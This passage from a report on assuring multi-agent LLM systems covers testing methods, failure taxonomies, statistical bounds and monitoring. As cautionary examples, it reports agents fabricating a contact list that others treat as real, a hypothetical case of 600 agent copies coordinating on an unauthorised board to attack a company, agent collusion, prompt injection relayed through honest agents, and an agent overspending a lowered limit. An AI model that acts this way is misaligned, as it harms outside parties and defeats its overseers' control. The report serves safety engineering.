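*Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (Bollig, Függer and Nowak, 2026) describes software for coordinating agents. A developer writes one workflow for the whole group, and the software derives a separate program for each agent. This program, not the language model, determines when the agent sends or waits for a message. Bollig and colleagues give a computer-checked proof that agents following these programs can't deadlock. The workflow can also guarantee that an agent takes a certain action only after a person has approved it. The proof doesn't cover whether the agents answer correctly or complete the task. Because the workflow is fixed, the agents also can't reorganise their work when something unexpected happens.

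Permissions are also good candidates for proof, because ordinary software enforces them. Brooker and Desai describe Firecracker, the program that separates a customer's virtual machine from the computer it runs on. AWS doesn't know what software a customer will run, so its engineers proved that key properties of this boundary hold whatever the virtual machine does. The same approach suits language-model agents. If a payment agent can reach the bank only through a program that rejects transfers above $10,000, engineers can verify that program without predicting what the agent will request.

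When checking every reachable state is impractical, a program can check messages as agents send them. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) takes this approach, applying fixed rules to each message in negotiations between agents. This can stop a forbidden message, but it gives no assurance about sequences of events that haven't happened yet.

Limits on individual agents may not prevent them from causing harm together. Even if each of the two booksellers' programs had been allowed to change only its own prices, the textbook would still have reached $23 million.

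## Testing assembled systems of AI agents

Nobody can list in advance everything a language-model agent might write or do, so formal models and rule-based simulations both leave out part of its behaviour. Engineers can instead run the real agents together and observe how they behave. This takes more work than testing each agent separately, and a company that has already approved every agent may think it unnecessary.

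Every agent can pass its own evaluation while the group still fails, because some failures arise only from interactions between agents. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) call this the agent-system evaluation gap in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government.

### Why separate approvals don't add up

In one example, a contractor asks a company chatbot for a flight to Sydney and two nights in a hotel near a conference. The chatbot can look up the dates and venue, and it sends a written request to a booking agent. The request is accurate but doesn't mention where the contractor is leaving from. Most travellers are executives flying from the head office's city, so the booking agent assumes this one is too and books a business-class seat from the wrong airport.

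Both agents could easily have passed separate tests. The chatbot summarised the request accurately, and the booking agent would have handled a complete request well. A tester who examines one agent chooses its inputs, but in the assembled system they come from another agent and may be incomplete in ways the tester didn't think of.

Agents may also behave completely differently after several rounds of interaction. Tests with single prompts can't reveal this, as Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, the predecessor of the 2026 report.

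The 2026 report describes a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a group chat and files. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 model invented a list of 93 contacts and asked a Claude model to look it up. The Claude model created an empty file with a matching name. Other agents treated the file as proof that the list was real, and four of them searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them it didn't exist. Testing o3 alone might have shown that it invents things, but not that other agents would treat an empty file as proof of what it invented.

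*Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2025) argues that feedback and conflicting incentives can make a group of models fail even if each model follows its rules. It proposes measures such as the time an error takes to reach half the agents. The paper contains no experiments, so it gives a reason to test groups but no estimate of how often they fail.

For many current systems the gap may be small. In mid-2026, Reid and colleagues consulted companies in several industries and found that few had deliberately connected their agents. In narrow customer-service systems, one agent often hands the whole request to a specialist and takes no further part, so the agents have few chances to misunderstand each other. The gap matters more when agents exchange messages over many rounds or work on shared files.

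### Tracing a failure to an interaction

A group of agents may fail for reasons other than the interaction between them. To find out whether interaction is the cause, testers can run the agents alone, then together, and then together with one link cut or one agent replaced.

Suppose an insurer uses five agents in a chain. They read the claim form, find the policy, estimate the damage, calculate the payment and write to the customer. All the numbers in this example are invented. Each agent succeeds on 99% of claims when testers give it correct inputs. If the errors are independent and any one of them spoils the result, the chain should succeed with a probability of

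0.99⁵ ≈ 0.951, or 95.1%.

Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026), in *The Six Sigma Agent*, use the same formula to show that even if each step succeeds 99% of the time, a chain of 100 steps succeeds only 36.6% of the time.

The testers now run the five agents together on 2,000 claims, and the system handles only 90% correctly. They have to explain why this is 5.1 percentage points below the expected 95.1%, a gap far larger than chance would produce in a sample of this size.

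Correlated errors can't explain the chain's low success rate. They weaken a vote among several agents, but they help a chain, because two errors on the same claim spoil only one claim. If five agents each succeed on 99% of claims when tested alone, and all fail on the same claims, the chain succeeds 99% of the time. If no two agents fail on the same claim, it succeeds 95% of the time. A rate clearly below 95% therefore means that some agent does worse in the chain than it did alone, or that every agent passes by its own standard and the result is still wrong.

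To locate the problem, the testers cut one link at a time. They use the same claims and agents, but give the agent after the cut a correct input instead of the previous agent's message. Errors before the cut no longer affect the result, so the predicted rate is higher.

| Link cut | Predicted success | Measured success | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.1% | 90.0% | 5.1 points |
| Form to policy | 96.1% | 91.0% | 5.1 points |
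| Policy to damage | 97.0% | 91.7% | 5.3 points |
| Damage to payment | 98.0% | 98.2% | None |
| Payment to letter | 99.0% | 98.9% | 0.1 points |

The shortfall disappears when the testers cut the link between the damage agent and the payment agent, so they read the messages sent over that link. On about one claim in 20, the damage agent has already subtracted the deductible, the part of the damage that the customer pays. For $1,000 of damage and a $200 deductible, it passes on $800. The payment agent then subtracts another $200, and the customer receives $600. The damage agent's own test accepted $800 because that is what the insurer owes, and the payment agent's test always used amounts before the deductible.

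Cutting the last link also removes the shortfall, but only because the letter agent then receives the correct payment whatever the others have done.

The testers can also replace one agent at a time. The success rate returns to about 95% if they substitute a damage agent that always reports the full amount, or if they keep the old damage agent and substitute a payment agent that asks which amount it has received. Neither agent is therefore the sole cause. The insurer could keep both and require messages to have a separate field for the amount before the deductible. Reid and colleagues consider such fixed message formats one of the most effective technical measures against misunderstandings between agents.

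### What cutting a link can and cannot establish

In *SoK*, a review of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) distinguish four ways interaction can contribute to a harmful effect. They propose telling most of these ways apart by removing the relevant relation between agents.

| Type of effect | What happens without the link | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited | It stays about the same | An agent misreads a handwritten date |
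| Amplified | It is less likely, less widespread or less harmful | An invented contact list occupies four agents for days |
| Caused by the combination | It disappears | Two agents subtract the same deductible |
| Multi-agent by definition | The question no longer makes sense | Two sellers' agents collude |

Collusion requires at least two parties, so a test with a single seller can't show whether collusion has stopped. Testers need comparisons that preserve the relationship between the sellers, for example by leaving both in the market and changing their instructions.

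The distinction matters in security research because a successful attack on a group of agents may be an ordinary attack on one of them. If a malicious web page fools an agent equally often whether it works alone or with other agents, a better defence for that agent may be enough. Yang and colleagues also cite attacks in which malicious content passes through several honest agents until it reaches one with access to a powerful tool. The agent that first reads the content can't use the tool, so testing that agent alone would make the attack look harmless.

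Yang and colleagues audited 44 works on evaluation and benchmarks and found that isolating the effect of interaction remains an open problem. A result from a multi-agent benchmark is therefore weak evidence of a multi-agent problem unless the researchers also report results without the interaction. Yang and colleagues also call for measures that are comparable across studies, tests that work with different system designs, and ways to evaluate systems that new agents can join.

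Cutting one link at a time can miss failures caused by interaction. If an agent receives the same false information from two others, cutting either link alone changes nothing, so testers would have to cut both. Ten agents that can all message each other have 90 one-way links and 4,005 pairs of links. Testing every pair would therefore take thousands of runs, and larger systems would need far more.

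A cut can also change more than the tester intends. An agent that no longer receives messages has less to read and more time for its task, which could improve its work whatever the messages contained. Yang and colleagues recommend varying one feature of a system at a time where possible and reporting any other features that change with it. In the insurance example, the testers could replace the damage agent's messages with correct ones of similar length. Messages recorded from the full chain would mislead them, as recordings of the booksellers' prices would.

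Interaction can also help. If the letter agent noticed that a payment looked too low and sent it back, the chain might succeed more often than the formula predicts. The same tests would show which link is worth keeping.

### From a simulated office to real customers

Whether a test says anything about real use depends on how closely it resembles it. In their 2025 report, Reid and colleagues recommend four stages, each of which exposes more people to possible harm:

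1. simplified simulations, which give early clues about how the agents interact;
2. tests in a sandbox, an isolated environment with realistic constraints;
3. a limited pilot in the real world with extra safeguards and human supervision;
4. full deployment with monitoring.

Unlike the runway models, a first-stage simulation contains the actual language models, and only their surroundings are artificial. Engineers should configure the agents exactly as they will deploy them. Reid and colleagues warn that rewording an agent's instructions or adding a tool effectively creates a different agent. They suggest rewording instructions without changing their meaning to see whether the group's behaviour changes. If it does, a good result with one wording gives little assurance.

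Engineers also need to repeat each run, since the same agents can produce different outcomes from the same starting situation. Repeated runs under normal conditions may still miss a rare failure, so engineers should also cause problems deliberately, such as by delaying a message, making two tools return contradictory results, or adding a faulty agent.

Some problems appear only if the situation changes during a run. The 2026 report gives an example in which a purchasing agent has permission to spend $20,000. Its owner lowers the limit to $10,000 while the agent is negotiating, but the agent checked the limit only at the start and agrees to a price above $10,000. A test in which the limit never changes would miss this problem.

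The 2025 report gives five questions for judging whether a test supports the conclusion people draw from it. The examples below apply them to the insurer.

| Type of validity | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Does the test cover all relevant cases? | Do some of the test claims lack a policy number? |
| Criterion | Does the result agree with a trusted standard or real outcomes? | Do higher test scores go with fewer wrong payments in practice? |
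| Construct | Does the test measure what it is meant to measure? | Does it count correct payments or only completed claims? |
| External | Does the result hold in other settings? | Do the agents do as well with blurred photographs from customers? |
| Consequential | What happens if people rely on a wrong result? | How many customers would receive too little money? |

A test can do well on one of these and badly on another. The insurer's 2,000 claims might measure correct payments accurately but include no claim with two damaged cars. The pilot stage is more realistic than a sandbox, but Reid and colleagues note that its extra supervision may hide coordination problems. If a clerk quietly corrects every double deduction during the pilot, the deductions will reach customers once the clerk leaves.

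To allow for such differences, they suggest multiplying the failure rate from a simulation by a safety factor. With a measured rate of 2% and a factor of three, an organisation would plan for 6%. They recommend a larger factor for complicated environments, but choosing it is a matter of judgement. Another reason to cause difficulties deliberately is that the method gives no protection against a failure that never occurred in the simulation, because three times zero is zero.

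Reid and colleagues also advise comparing the group with a single agent that does the same job. If the single agent does equally well, the organisation can use it instead and avoid the interaction problems.

### What failure records show

The best-known classification of failures in groups of language-model agents is the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which Cemri and colleagues published in 2025. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), it covers 1,642 traces (records of what agents did and wrote during a task) from seven software frameworks. MAST groups 14 types of failure into three categories, which *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) defines as follows.

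| Category | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| System design | Agents violate their task or role instructions, or have no rule for when to stop |
| Misalignment between agents | Agents ignore each other's input, drift off the task or restart the conversation |
| Task verification | Agents check the result wrongly or not thoroughly enough |

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a chain of agents that estimated probabilities. Later agents didn't check whether earlier ones had found any substantial evidence, and the group gave a confident answer anyway. In another case, the agents criticised each other's estimates until a minority view disappeared.

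Patel and colleagues recount that Cemri and colleagues also found that a single agent often did better than a group using the same model. That comparison is stronger evidence that coordination causes problems than the number of failures in each category, because a group can fail in many ways unrelated to interaction, such as ignoring instructions or failing to check its work, and a single agent can fail in these ways too.

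Cemri and colleagues used a language model to label the traces because there were so many. The model agreed with human experts 94% of the time, with a kappa of 0.77, according to *Ask Your Advisor* (2026). Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

Trained annotators also disagree with each other fairly often. For *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three annotators with software-engineering backgrounds sorted failures into four categories based on MAST. Their agreement on the main category had a kappa of 0.62. All three picked the same step as the point of failure in 74% of cases, and at least two did in 96%. Cutting a link could help settle where a run went wrong.

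Automatic judges have similar problems. *MAESTRO* (2026) reports that different language models can disagree about the cause of a faulty run, and that faulty runs often finish without an error message. An engineer who checks only crashed runs would miss many failures, including every double deduction at the insurer.

**Comparing different systems.** The categories can mislead when one system allows more communication than another. *Ask Your Advisor* points out that several types of failure can occur only if agents communicate. Adding an adviser to an agent that worked alone can therefore increase the number of ignored messages even if overall results improve. In that study's software-repair tasks, agents often ignored advice when they hadn't chosen when to ask for it.

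MAST is also based on systems whose agents share a coordinator and a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) found that three of MAST's failure types, including the loss of conversation history, don't arise when each agent keeps its own records. Systems of that kind have other problems that MAST doesn't cover, such as agents never discovering what another agent can do.

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sorts 3,211 failed runs into 26 detailed types within 11 broader groups. Random samples of 50 runs included all 11 groups but only 81% of the detailed types. Samples of 500 included 95%, and even samples of 2,000 sometimes missed a type. Examining a few dozen failures is therefore enough to learn what usually goes wrong in a system like this, but not to rule out rare problems. The percentages also cover only the types already found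 in the full set.

### Breaking a rule that no single agent breaks

A group of agents can also break a company's rules while completing its task. *EAIR* (Ma, Shukla and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Microsoft and two universities, uses customer compensation as its main example. Several service agents may each give a customer credit up to their own limit, but the company also caps the total. If, to use invented amounts, the cap is $200 and each agent can approve up to $80, three credits of $70 exceed the cap although every agent stays within its limit.

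As with the purchasing agents' shared budget, a reviewer could have found this by adding up the limits. The five service roles in the study could each pay out $80, for a total of $400. A test can show whether the agents actually exceed the cap, and whether they do so more often when their instructions pressure them to meet targets.

Ma and colleagues count a broken rule as an interaction failure only if the tester identifies where the agents interact, shows how this interaction contributed, shows that the rule was broken, and cites the steps in the record that prove it. They leave the case undecided if the evidence is insufficient. These conditions prevent testers from blaming interaction for every mistake in a multi-agent system.

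They list 13 risks, such as two agents approving each other's requests, or several reports seeming to confirm a fact when they all come from one source. To study some of these risks, they built five small simulated workplaces. In the compensation workplace, agents can check a customer's earlier payments and ask a finance agent to approve larger ones. A program checks whether the payments add up to more than the cap. It separately records whether the customer's problem was solved, because a test that counted only solved problems would pass a run that overspent.

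The study also tests repairs. One agent reads the record of a run, without being told which risk the workplace was built to show, and identifies where the failure arose. Another changes the controls at that point, for example by adding a permission check, and a third reviews the change. The workplace then runs again with the same models and task. As with cutting a link, the agents stay the same and only their interactions change.

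Ma and colleagues found recurring interaction failures for every kind of rule they studied, and they used the records to guide repairs. But they designed the workplaces to make particular failures visible, so the results can't show how often real companies would have the same problems. To find out, a company would have to build a version of these workplaces with its own rules, agents and records.

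### When no one can assemble the whole system

The insurer can test its chain because it controls all five agents. Reid and colleagues call this singular governance and distinguish it from two other tiers, in which outside parties own some of the agents.

| Tier | Who governs the agents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation governs them all | The insurer's five agents |
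| Federated governance | Several organisations follow shared rules, but each governs its own agents | Repair garages' agents send estimates to the insurer under a contract |
| Open environment | No common authority | Customers' personal agents contact the insurer over the internet |

A company can move to another tier without noticing. If the insurer built its claims service for people and a customer uses an AI assistant to fill in the form, the system now includes an agent that the insurer has never tested and can't inspect.

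Reid and colleagues describe a joint evaluation gap under federated governance, in which each organisation can thoroughly test its own part of the system but none can run the whole system. The insurer can't copy a garage's agent into its own sandbox because it doesn't have the agent's model, instructions or records, and the garage has the same difficulty with the insurer's agents.

The shared rules could close this gap by requiring all participants to test their agents together in a common environment. Reid and colleagues note that several projects are developing such environments. The participants would have to agree on who runs the tests and who sees the results, which may be difficult if they are competitors.

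Without a common environment, the insurer could build its own imitation of a garage's agent. Reid and colleagues suggest copies of one's own agents as one option, but consider such tests less valid than joint ones. Testing with a copy could miss the kind of problem the test is meant to find. If the imitation garage uses the insurer's own agent, both sides probably define "repair cost" the same way, while a real garage might leave out tax. The insurer would learn more from several imitations that use different models and definitions.

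In an open environment, even joint testing wouldn't be enough, because nobody knows which agents will take part. Testers could also greatly overestimate the number of independent participants if they counted each agent as a separate party. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, researchers traced more than 1.5 million registered agents to only about 17,000 people.

The other agents may also behave differently during a test. One example shows that an agent can deceive the insurer, but a hundred honest conversations don't rule it out. A test that matches today's environment may be out of date in six months, partly because deployed agents change that environment.

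Reid and colleagues therefore suggest that organisations in open environments either restrict what their agents can do or try to establish trust through voluntary standards. The infrastructure for such standards is still immature. An insurer that chooses restrictions could let its customer-facing agent accept documents but not approve payments. The insurer could then test whether a hostile agent can get past these restrictions, without having to predict every agent that might contact its own.

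### Agents that only seem to be isolated

Even an organisation that runs all the agents may misjudge which of them form a system. In a hypothetical case, a developer gives 1,000 copies of an agent the same cybersecurity tasks and believes that each copy works in isolation.

The copies exchange messages and files on a board that nobody authorised, and 600 of them join an attack on an outside company. When the company complains, the developer starts by reading one agent's record.

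That record might show that the agent read a message or took part in the attack. It couldn't show that 600 agents had joined while 400 had not, or how an idea had spread from one agent to the others. To learn either, the developer would have to combine the records of many agents with the contents of the board.

Testers can treat the results of 1,000 agents as 1,000 separate trials only if the agents work separately. Once the agents share messages and files, one agent's success may depend on what another discovered, so the results partly describe the group. An evaluator who averaged the scores without knowing about this sharing could easily mistake the group's ability for that of a typical agent.

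Even the combined records might not show how many agents would have attacked the company without the board. Some might have tried it on their own, and others might have joined only after reading about it there. Finding out would take a comparison like the insurer's, in which the same safely contained agents attempt the same tasks with and without a way to communicate.

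## What whole-system results can support in an assurance case

Suppose the developer removes the message board, contains the agents properly and repeats the test, and none of the 1,000 agents attacks anyone. How much confidence this result justifies depends on the number of runs, how closely they resembled real use, and whether the agents have changed since.

If a model check or an STPA finds no problems, confidence in that result depends on the quality of the model or the analysts, which the result doesn't show. When tests or random simulation runs find no failures, engineers can at least calculate how high the failure rate could still be.

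### How much a clean series of tests can show

Let p be the probability that a run ends in failure. If the runs are independent and p stays the same, the probability that n runs in a row are clean is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

The 95% upper bound is the value of p for which this probability is 5%. If the true failure rate were any higher, a clean series of this length would occur less than once in 20 attempts. Taking the natural logarithm of both sides of (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

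n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

If each of the 1,000 agents completes one clean run, the developer can say with 95% confidence that no more than about three runs in 1,000 would end in an attack. To show a rate below one in a million, the developer would need about 3 million clean runs. The 3 million tasks for the two payment checkers came from the same calculation.

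The rule applies only if nothing fails. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the developer would need 4.7 million runs instead of 3 million. If engineers repair the fault, they should, strictly speaking, restart the count from zero, because the repair may have introduced a new fault.

The runs must also cover many different situations. Three million runs made up of 3,000 situations, each repeated 1,000 times, could show that the agents rarely fail at random in those situations. But they sample only 3,000 situations, so up to one real situation in 1,000 could still cause a failure every time.

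Safety targets are often far stricter than one in 1,000. Nick Tudor, writing in the SCSC newsletter *Safety Systems* (2025), gives the limits that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sets for high-risk drone operations. The table shows the stricter of two sets of limits and the testing time that the 3/n rule implies.

| Severity of the failure | Highest allowed probability per flight hour | Clean flight hours needed | Time for 100 drones flying day and night |
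|---|---|---|---|
| Major | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 12.5 days |
| Hazardous | 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 3.4 years |
| Catastrophic | 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 342 years |

For large airliners, each kind of failure that could destroy the aircraft should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Demonstrating this with a single aircraft would take about 342,000 years of flight without such a failure. Butler and Finelli concluded in 1993 that no realistic amount of testing could establish such rates for life-critical software. EASA specifies how rigorous the development process must be for each severity of failure, so the case for a drone doesn't depend only on counting flights.

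Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, by asking what a clean record implies about the future. In a simple version of their argument, someone begins with no opinion about the failure rate and then sees t hours without a failure. The probability of another s hours without a failure is then

t / (t + s).

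After 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, a system has about a 99% chance of running for another ten hours without one, but only a 50% chance of running for another 1,000. Much higher confidence requires good reasons that predate the test, such as a proof or long experience with a very similar system. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that such reasons could be strong enough for the most extreme reliability targets.

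### When agents and conditions keep changing

Both calculations assume that the system stays the same, which is reasonable for a fixed, isolated program but not for most groups of AI agents. Suppose a company can run 100,000 tests a month and updates one of its agents every month. Each version gets at most 100,000 runs, so the bound never falls below three in 100,000, even if the company tests for ten years without a failure. The company could combine runs from several versions only if it had separate grounds for believing that each update was harmless.

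An agent that learns during the tests causes the same problem without an update. Its early runs describe an agent that no longer exists.

Differences between test conditions and real use can matter even more. Suppose 1% of real situations are of a kind that the tests never include, and the system fails in a tenth of them. Its failure rate in use is then at least

0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001,

or one in 1,000, and no number of clean runs would reveal it. Testing more situations would help more than repeating the same ones. If other agents can profit from a failure, they may also look for exactly the situations that the tests left out, and the 1% won't remain 1%. The fraudster who writes to the payment company has every reason to do this.

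Simulation makes millions of runs affordable, but the engineers still have to show that the model resembles the real system.

### Is a realistic model any easier to understand?

Ale and Slater (2023), in *Complexity for complexity*, doubt that better models will make this much easier. People build models because the real system is too complicated to follow. But to show emergent behaviour, a model has to include the interactions that make the system complicated, and the more faithfully it includes them, the harder it is to follow. Ale and Slater suggest that people may then need a second, simpler model to understand the first.

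Real systems normally don't fail, so a faithful model normally won't show a path to failure either. If each simulated evening on an emergency line has a one in a million chance of ending in failure, a team that simulates 10,000 evenings has a 99% chance of seeing no failures.

Ale and Slater also object that managers may not act on what a model finds. They list accidents with obvious causes. Flammable cladding was the main reason the fire at Grenfell Tower in London spread and killed 72 people, and similar fires had occurred for decades. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft that were vulnerable to a single point of failure crashed, killing 346 people. In each case, they say, top management knew that the design or building violated basic engineering principles. If managers don't act on warnings this plain, they may be even less likely to act on an intricate scenario from a computer model.

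The best reply to the first objection is that engineers can experiment on a model in ways they can't on the real system. They can stop it, go back ten minutes, remove one agent and run it again with the same callers. They don't need to understand the whole model to find out that removing the saving agent makes the problem disappear. Ale and Slater grant that even an intractable model can be useful, because it can run faster than real time and provide "hindsight before the fact". But they require that someone can still trace the cause of the failure.

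A model also doesn't have to match the real system in every respect to show emergence. A model with two multiplications can reproduce the booksellers' price spiral, and one with ten states can reproduce the timetable failure. Such models leave out nearly everything about the real system, but they are easy to understand. Engineers can use a detailed simulation to find a problem and a small model to explain it.

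This reply is much stronger when a simulation produces a failure than when it produces none, because a clean result still requires trust in the entire model. Ale and Slater's doubts therefore apply most strongly to the claim that a realistic simulation has shown a system to be safe.

Their objection about inaction is also right, but it isn't a reason to prefer simpler methods. Managers also ignored the warnings about cladding and single points of failure, which didn't come from complicated models. An assurance case can help if an unresolved finding blocks approval until a named person has answered it. The IET tells managers that they are responsible for presenting reality, and that correcting course early may be the best action. An explanation such as "the agent switched off the new server a minute before it was ready" is far more likely to persuade a manager than a chart of simulated risk.

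### Combining the two kinds of evidence

Design-review assurance is good at showing what failing parts can do, but the total risk also includes what working parts can do to each other. Whole-system analysis is good at showing those effects, so an assurance case needs both methods.

Suppose a fault tree for the emergency line shows that broken hardware leaves callers unanswered on one evening in 10 million, and the team has simulated 30,000 evenings without the agents causing a problem. If the inputs to the tree and the model are right, the upper bound on the total is

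0.0000001 + 0.0001 = 0.0001001,

or about one evening in 10,000. Nearly all of it comes from what the agents might still do together, so buying better servers would be a waste of money. Ten times as many simulated evenings would lower the bound to about one in 100,000.

The team could also change the design so that the claim depends less on counting. A small program could carry out all commands to switch off servers and reject any command for a server that is still loading. A model check could then show that no sequence of commands gets past this rule. The proof would assume that the program receives each server's correct status, and the team can test that assumption. If the status is right in all 30,000 test loadings, it is wrong in at most about one in 10,000.

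Engineers can support a claim that is too strong to test directly by combining two weaker claims. Suppose the agents create a dangerous situation at most once in 10,000 hours, and an independent monitor misses at most one dangerous situation in 10,000. Together they would cause harm at most once in 100 million hours. To support each bound with 95% confidence, a team needs 30,000 hours in which the agents create no dangerous situation, and 30,000 staged dangerous situations that the monitor catches. The team can then be at least 90% confident that both bounds hold. Testing the combined claim directly would take 300 million hours without harm.

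As with the two payment checkers, the multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent. If 1% of the dangerous situations also make the monitor fail, for example because the same faulty status report causes the danger and misleads the monitor, harm could occur once in a million hours, a hundred times as often as the multiplication predicts. Tests can't rule out such a connection at these rates, but a reviewer with a fault tree and a wiring diagram may well find it. Here, traditional methods check an assumption that the whole-system result depends on.

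### A cloakroom run by robots

In *AERoS*, Abeywickrama and Wilson (2023) set out a process for building an assurance case for a robot swarm. They adapted it from AMLAS, the University of York's guidance on assuring machine-learning components. Their example is a cloakroom at events with 50 to 10,000 attendees, where robots collect jackets in small boxes, store them and bring them back through a space that people also use. The process has six stages, and engineers can return to an earlier one whenever they find a problem.

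In the first stage, engineers set the scope by describing the cloakroom, the robots and what the swarm should achieve. The robots have cameras and laser sensors, and use Bluetooth to learn the approximate positions of their neighbours, since no robot can see the whole swarm. The engineers then look for hazards of the swarm as a whole, such as robots blocking an important path. One robot's fault can affect its neighbours and then the rest of the swarm, much as robots with dead motors held back the others in the swarm trials.

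In the second stage, the engineers turn the hazards into measurable requirements for performance, adaptability, human safety and the environment. For example, a robot must stay below 0.25 metres per second within three metres of an attendee, and below 0.5 metres per second within two metres of a trained worker. No more than 10% of the robots may stand still outside the delivery area, and each robot there must move at least once every 100 seconds. Other requirements limit how much the system may degrade if, for instance, half the robots lose the motors on half their wheels.

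A safety engineer reviewed these requirements, and Abeywickrama and Wilson checked all but one of them in a simulation of their laboratory, which measures four metres by four and is very small for a cloakroom. If an attendee stood in the middle, every robot would be within three metres and would always have to move slowly. The simulation therefore can't show how well robots speed up and slow down as they pass through a crowd. Abeywickrama and Wilson didn't simulate the requirement that people carry devices that report their location to the robots. A safety case would need other evidence for this requirement, because a robot can keep its distance from people only if it can locate them.

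In the third stage, the engineers decide what data they need and how they will judge the swarm. They must repeat the simulations with different faults and in different environments, giving each environment equal weight. They count a box as delivered only when all four of its feet are in the delivery zone and no robot is touching it. They also limit the information available to each robot, for example by setting a communication range of five metres. Without such limits, a simulated robot might rely on information that a real one would not have.

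In the fourth stage, engineers design the swarm's behaviour. They can write rules for individual robots, copy them from nature or let a program evolve them. They then run many robots together and check whether the desired behaviour emerges, for example whether the jackets arrive.

The fifth stage is to verify the behaviour against the safety requirements, using a method that depends on the requirement. Abeywickrama and Wilson recommend physical tests or simulation for broken motors, because the movements of a robot with a faulty wheel are hard to describe in a formal model. For the limit on robots standing still, they suggest a formal model that gives the probability of staying in each state. A test case might include enough boxes to become an obstacle.

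A swarm that passed this stage could still block a path, which was the original hazard. In a swarm of 100, ten robots could stand in the same doorway without exceeding the 10% limit. The rule about moving every 100 seconds would make each of them move eventually, but another could take its place. Testing against the 10% limit wouldn't reveal this, but a reviewer who compared the limit with the hazard could notice it in minutes.

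In the last stage, the engineers install the behaviour on the real robots. They record where they expect reality to differ from the tests, then try the robots in realistic situations, keeping a way to shut down the whole swarm. They might begin in a closed storage area where the robots can't get in the way of the emergency services.

At every stage, the engineers add their evidence to a prepared argument in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard way of drawing assurance arguments. The six arguments form the safety case, and the diagrams make it easy to see which evidence supports which claim. Abeywickrama and Wilson have yet to work through the whole process for a real swarm, and they left out robots that learn. AERoS is therefore a good plan for organising evidence about emergent behaviour, but there are no results yet on how many dangers it would catch.

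### Keeping the case true after approval

The cloakroom's safety case could be correct on opening night and wrong a month later, after new software or a change of venue. An SCSC working group addresses this problem in its *Guidance on the Through-Life Assurance of Engineered Complex Systems (v2.0)*, issued in February 2026. Because complex systems can show emergent behaviour, the group recommends tools that take account of a system's complexity throughout its life, so assurance continues after the system enters service.

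The SCSC's *Safer Complex Systems Working Group (SCSWG)* also points out that new complex systems arise when people combine existing ones and then rely on the combination for safety. If a hospital connected its own scheduling agent to the emergency line, for example, neither organisation might think it had built a new system. This is another form of the evaluation gap for AI agents, since each side may already have approved its own part.

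The guidance is still changing. Hobbs and Parsons (2025) report in *Complex Systems Guidance* that the group tried the first version on possible projects and revised it after several surprises. A draft of version 2.1 followed in March 2026. Trying the guidance on possible projects is a sensible way to find gaps, but only a comparison of real projects could show whether it prevents accidents.

Wendy Owen, who led a workshop on continuing assurance in practice at the SCSC's 2025 symposium, reports in the SCSC newsletter that participants found it hard to deal with change because safety cases tend to be static once a project has passed a major stage. She recommends linking each version of the safety case to a version of the system, and preferably each requirement and design element to the part of the case that depends on it. If someone shortened the saving agent's waiting time from five minutes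 to three, the team could follow the link to the claims that need another look. Participants also wanted teams to look for hazards before making a change, and to involve people from different backgrounds so that they don't all overlook the same thing.

Some changes happen without anyone deciding to make them. The number of callers may grow, or a server may gradually take longer to load. Engineers can notice these changes only by monitoring the system in operation. *Monitoring RAS operation*, the University of York's guidance for robots and autonomous systems, recommends choosing what to monitor by going through the assumptions in the assurance case. If safety depends on an assumption that could stop being true, such as that a camera has enough light, someone should monitor it. For the emergency line, the list might look like this.

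| Assumption in the safety case | What to monitor | What to do if it no longer holds |
|---|---|---|
| A new server is ready within six minutes | The loading time of every server | Keep spare servers running until the cause is clear |
| Only two agents can change the pool | The sender of every command | Block the unknown sender and repeat the STPA |
| Calls never double within five minutes | The number of calls each minute | Add capacity and repeat the simulation |

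Monitoring assumptions gives much earlier warning than counting accidents. Suppose the company loads 200 servers a day, one loading in 1,000 takes too long, and one slow loading in 1,000 leaves an emergency call unanswered. On average, the company would see its first slow loading after about five days and its first unanswered call after almost 14 years.

The count is useful only if the company also knows how many loadings went well. Ale and Slater call this the denominator problem. Five slow loadings are alarming if there were 50 loadings that month, but not if there were 50,000.

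They also warn that people may treat a near miss as a success because nothing bad happened. If a system has three independent safeguards and each is out of action 10% of the time, the chance that all three are out together is one in 1,000. If the company gets used to each of the first two being out half the time, that chance rises to one in 40. The change would shock an outsider, but the people who work there may have seen hundreds of days on which the third safeguard was enough.

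Leveson has proposed looking for early signs of trouble that are specific to each system. In *A systems approach*, she combines this with a management structure for deciding which signs to look for, monitoring them and acting on them. Acting on the signs matters as much as measuring them. Ale and Slater describe how the Dutch tax office used a self-learning program to detect childcare allowance fraud. The program learned to flag low-income single parents of colour, and the office wrongly stopped payments to about 30,000 people. A consultant later testified that he had advised the office to monitor the program continuously and catch unwanted effects before they reached anyone, but the office had ignored him.

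Monitoring also can't replace the evidence a system needs before it goes into service. It provides information only as fast as people use the system, so people who call in the first months are exposed to problems nobody has found yet. A company can limit that exposure by starting with few callers and having a human operator who can take over.

### Replace the traditional methods or supplement them?

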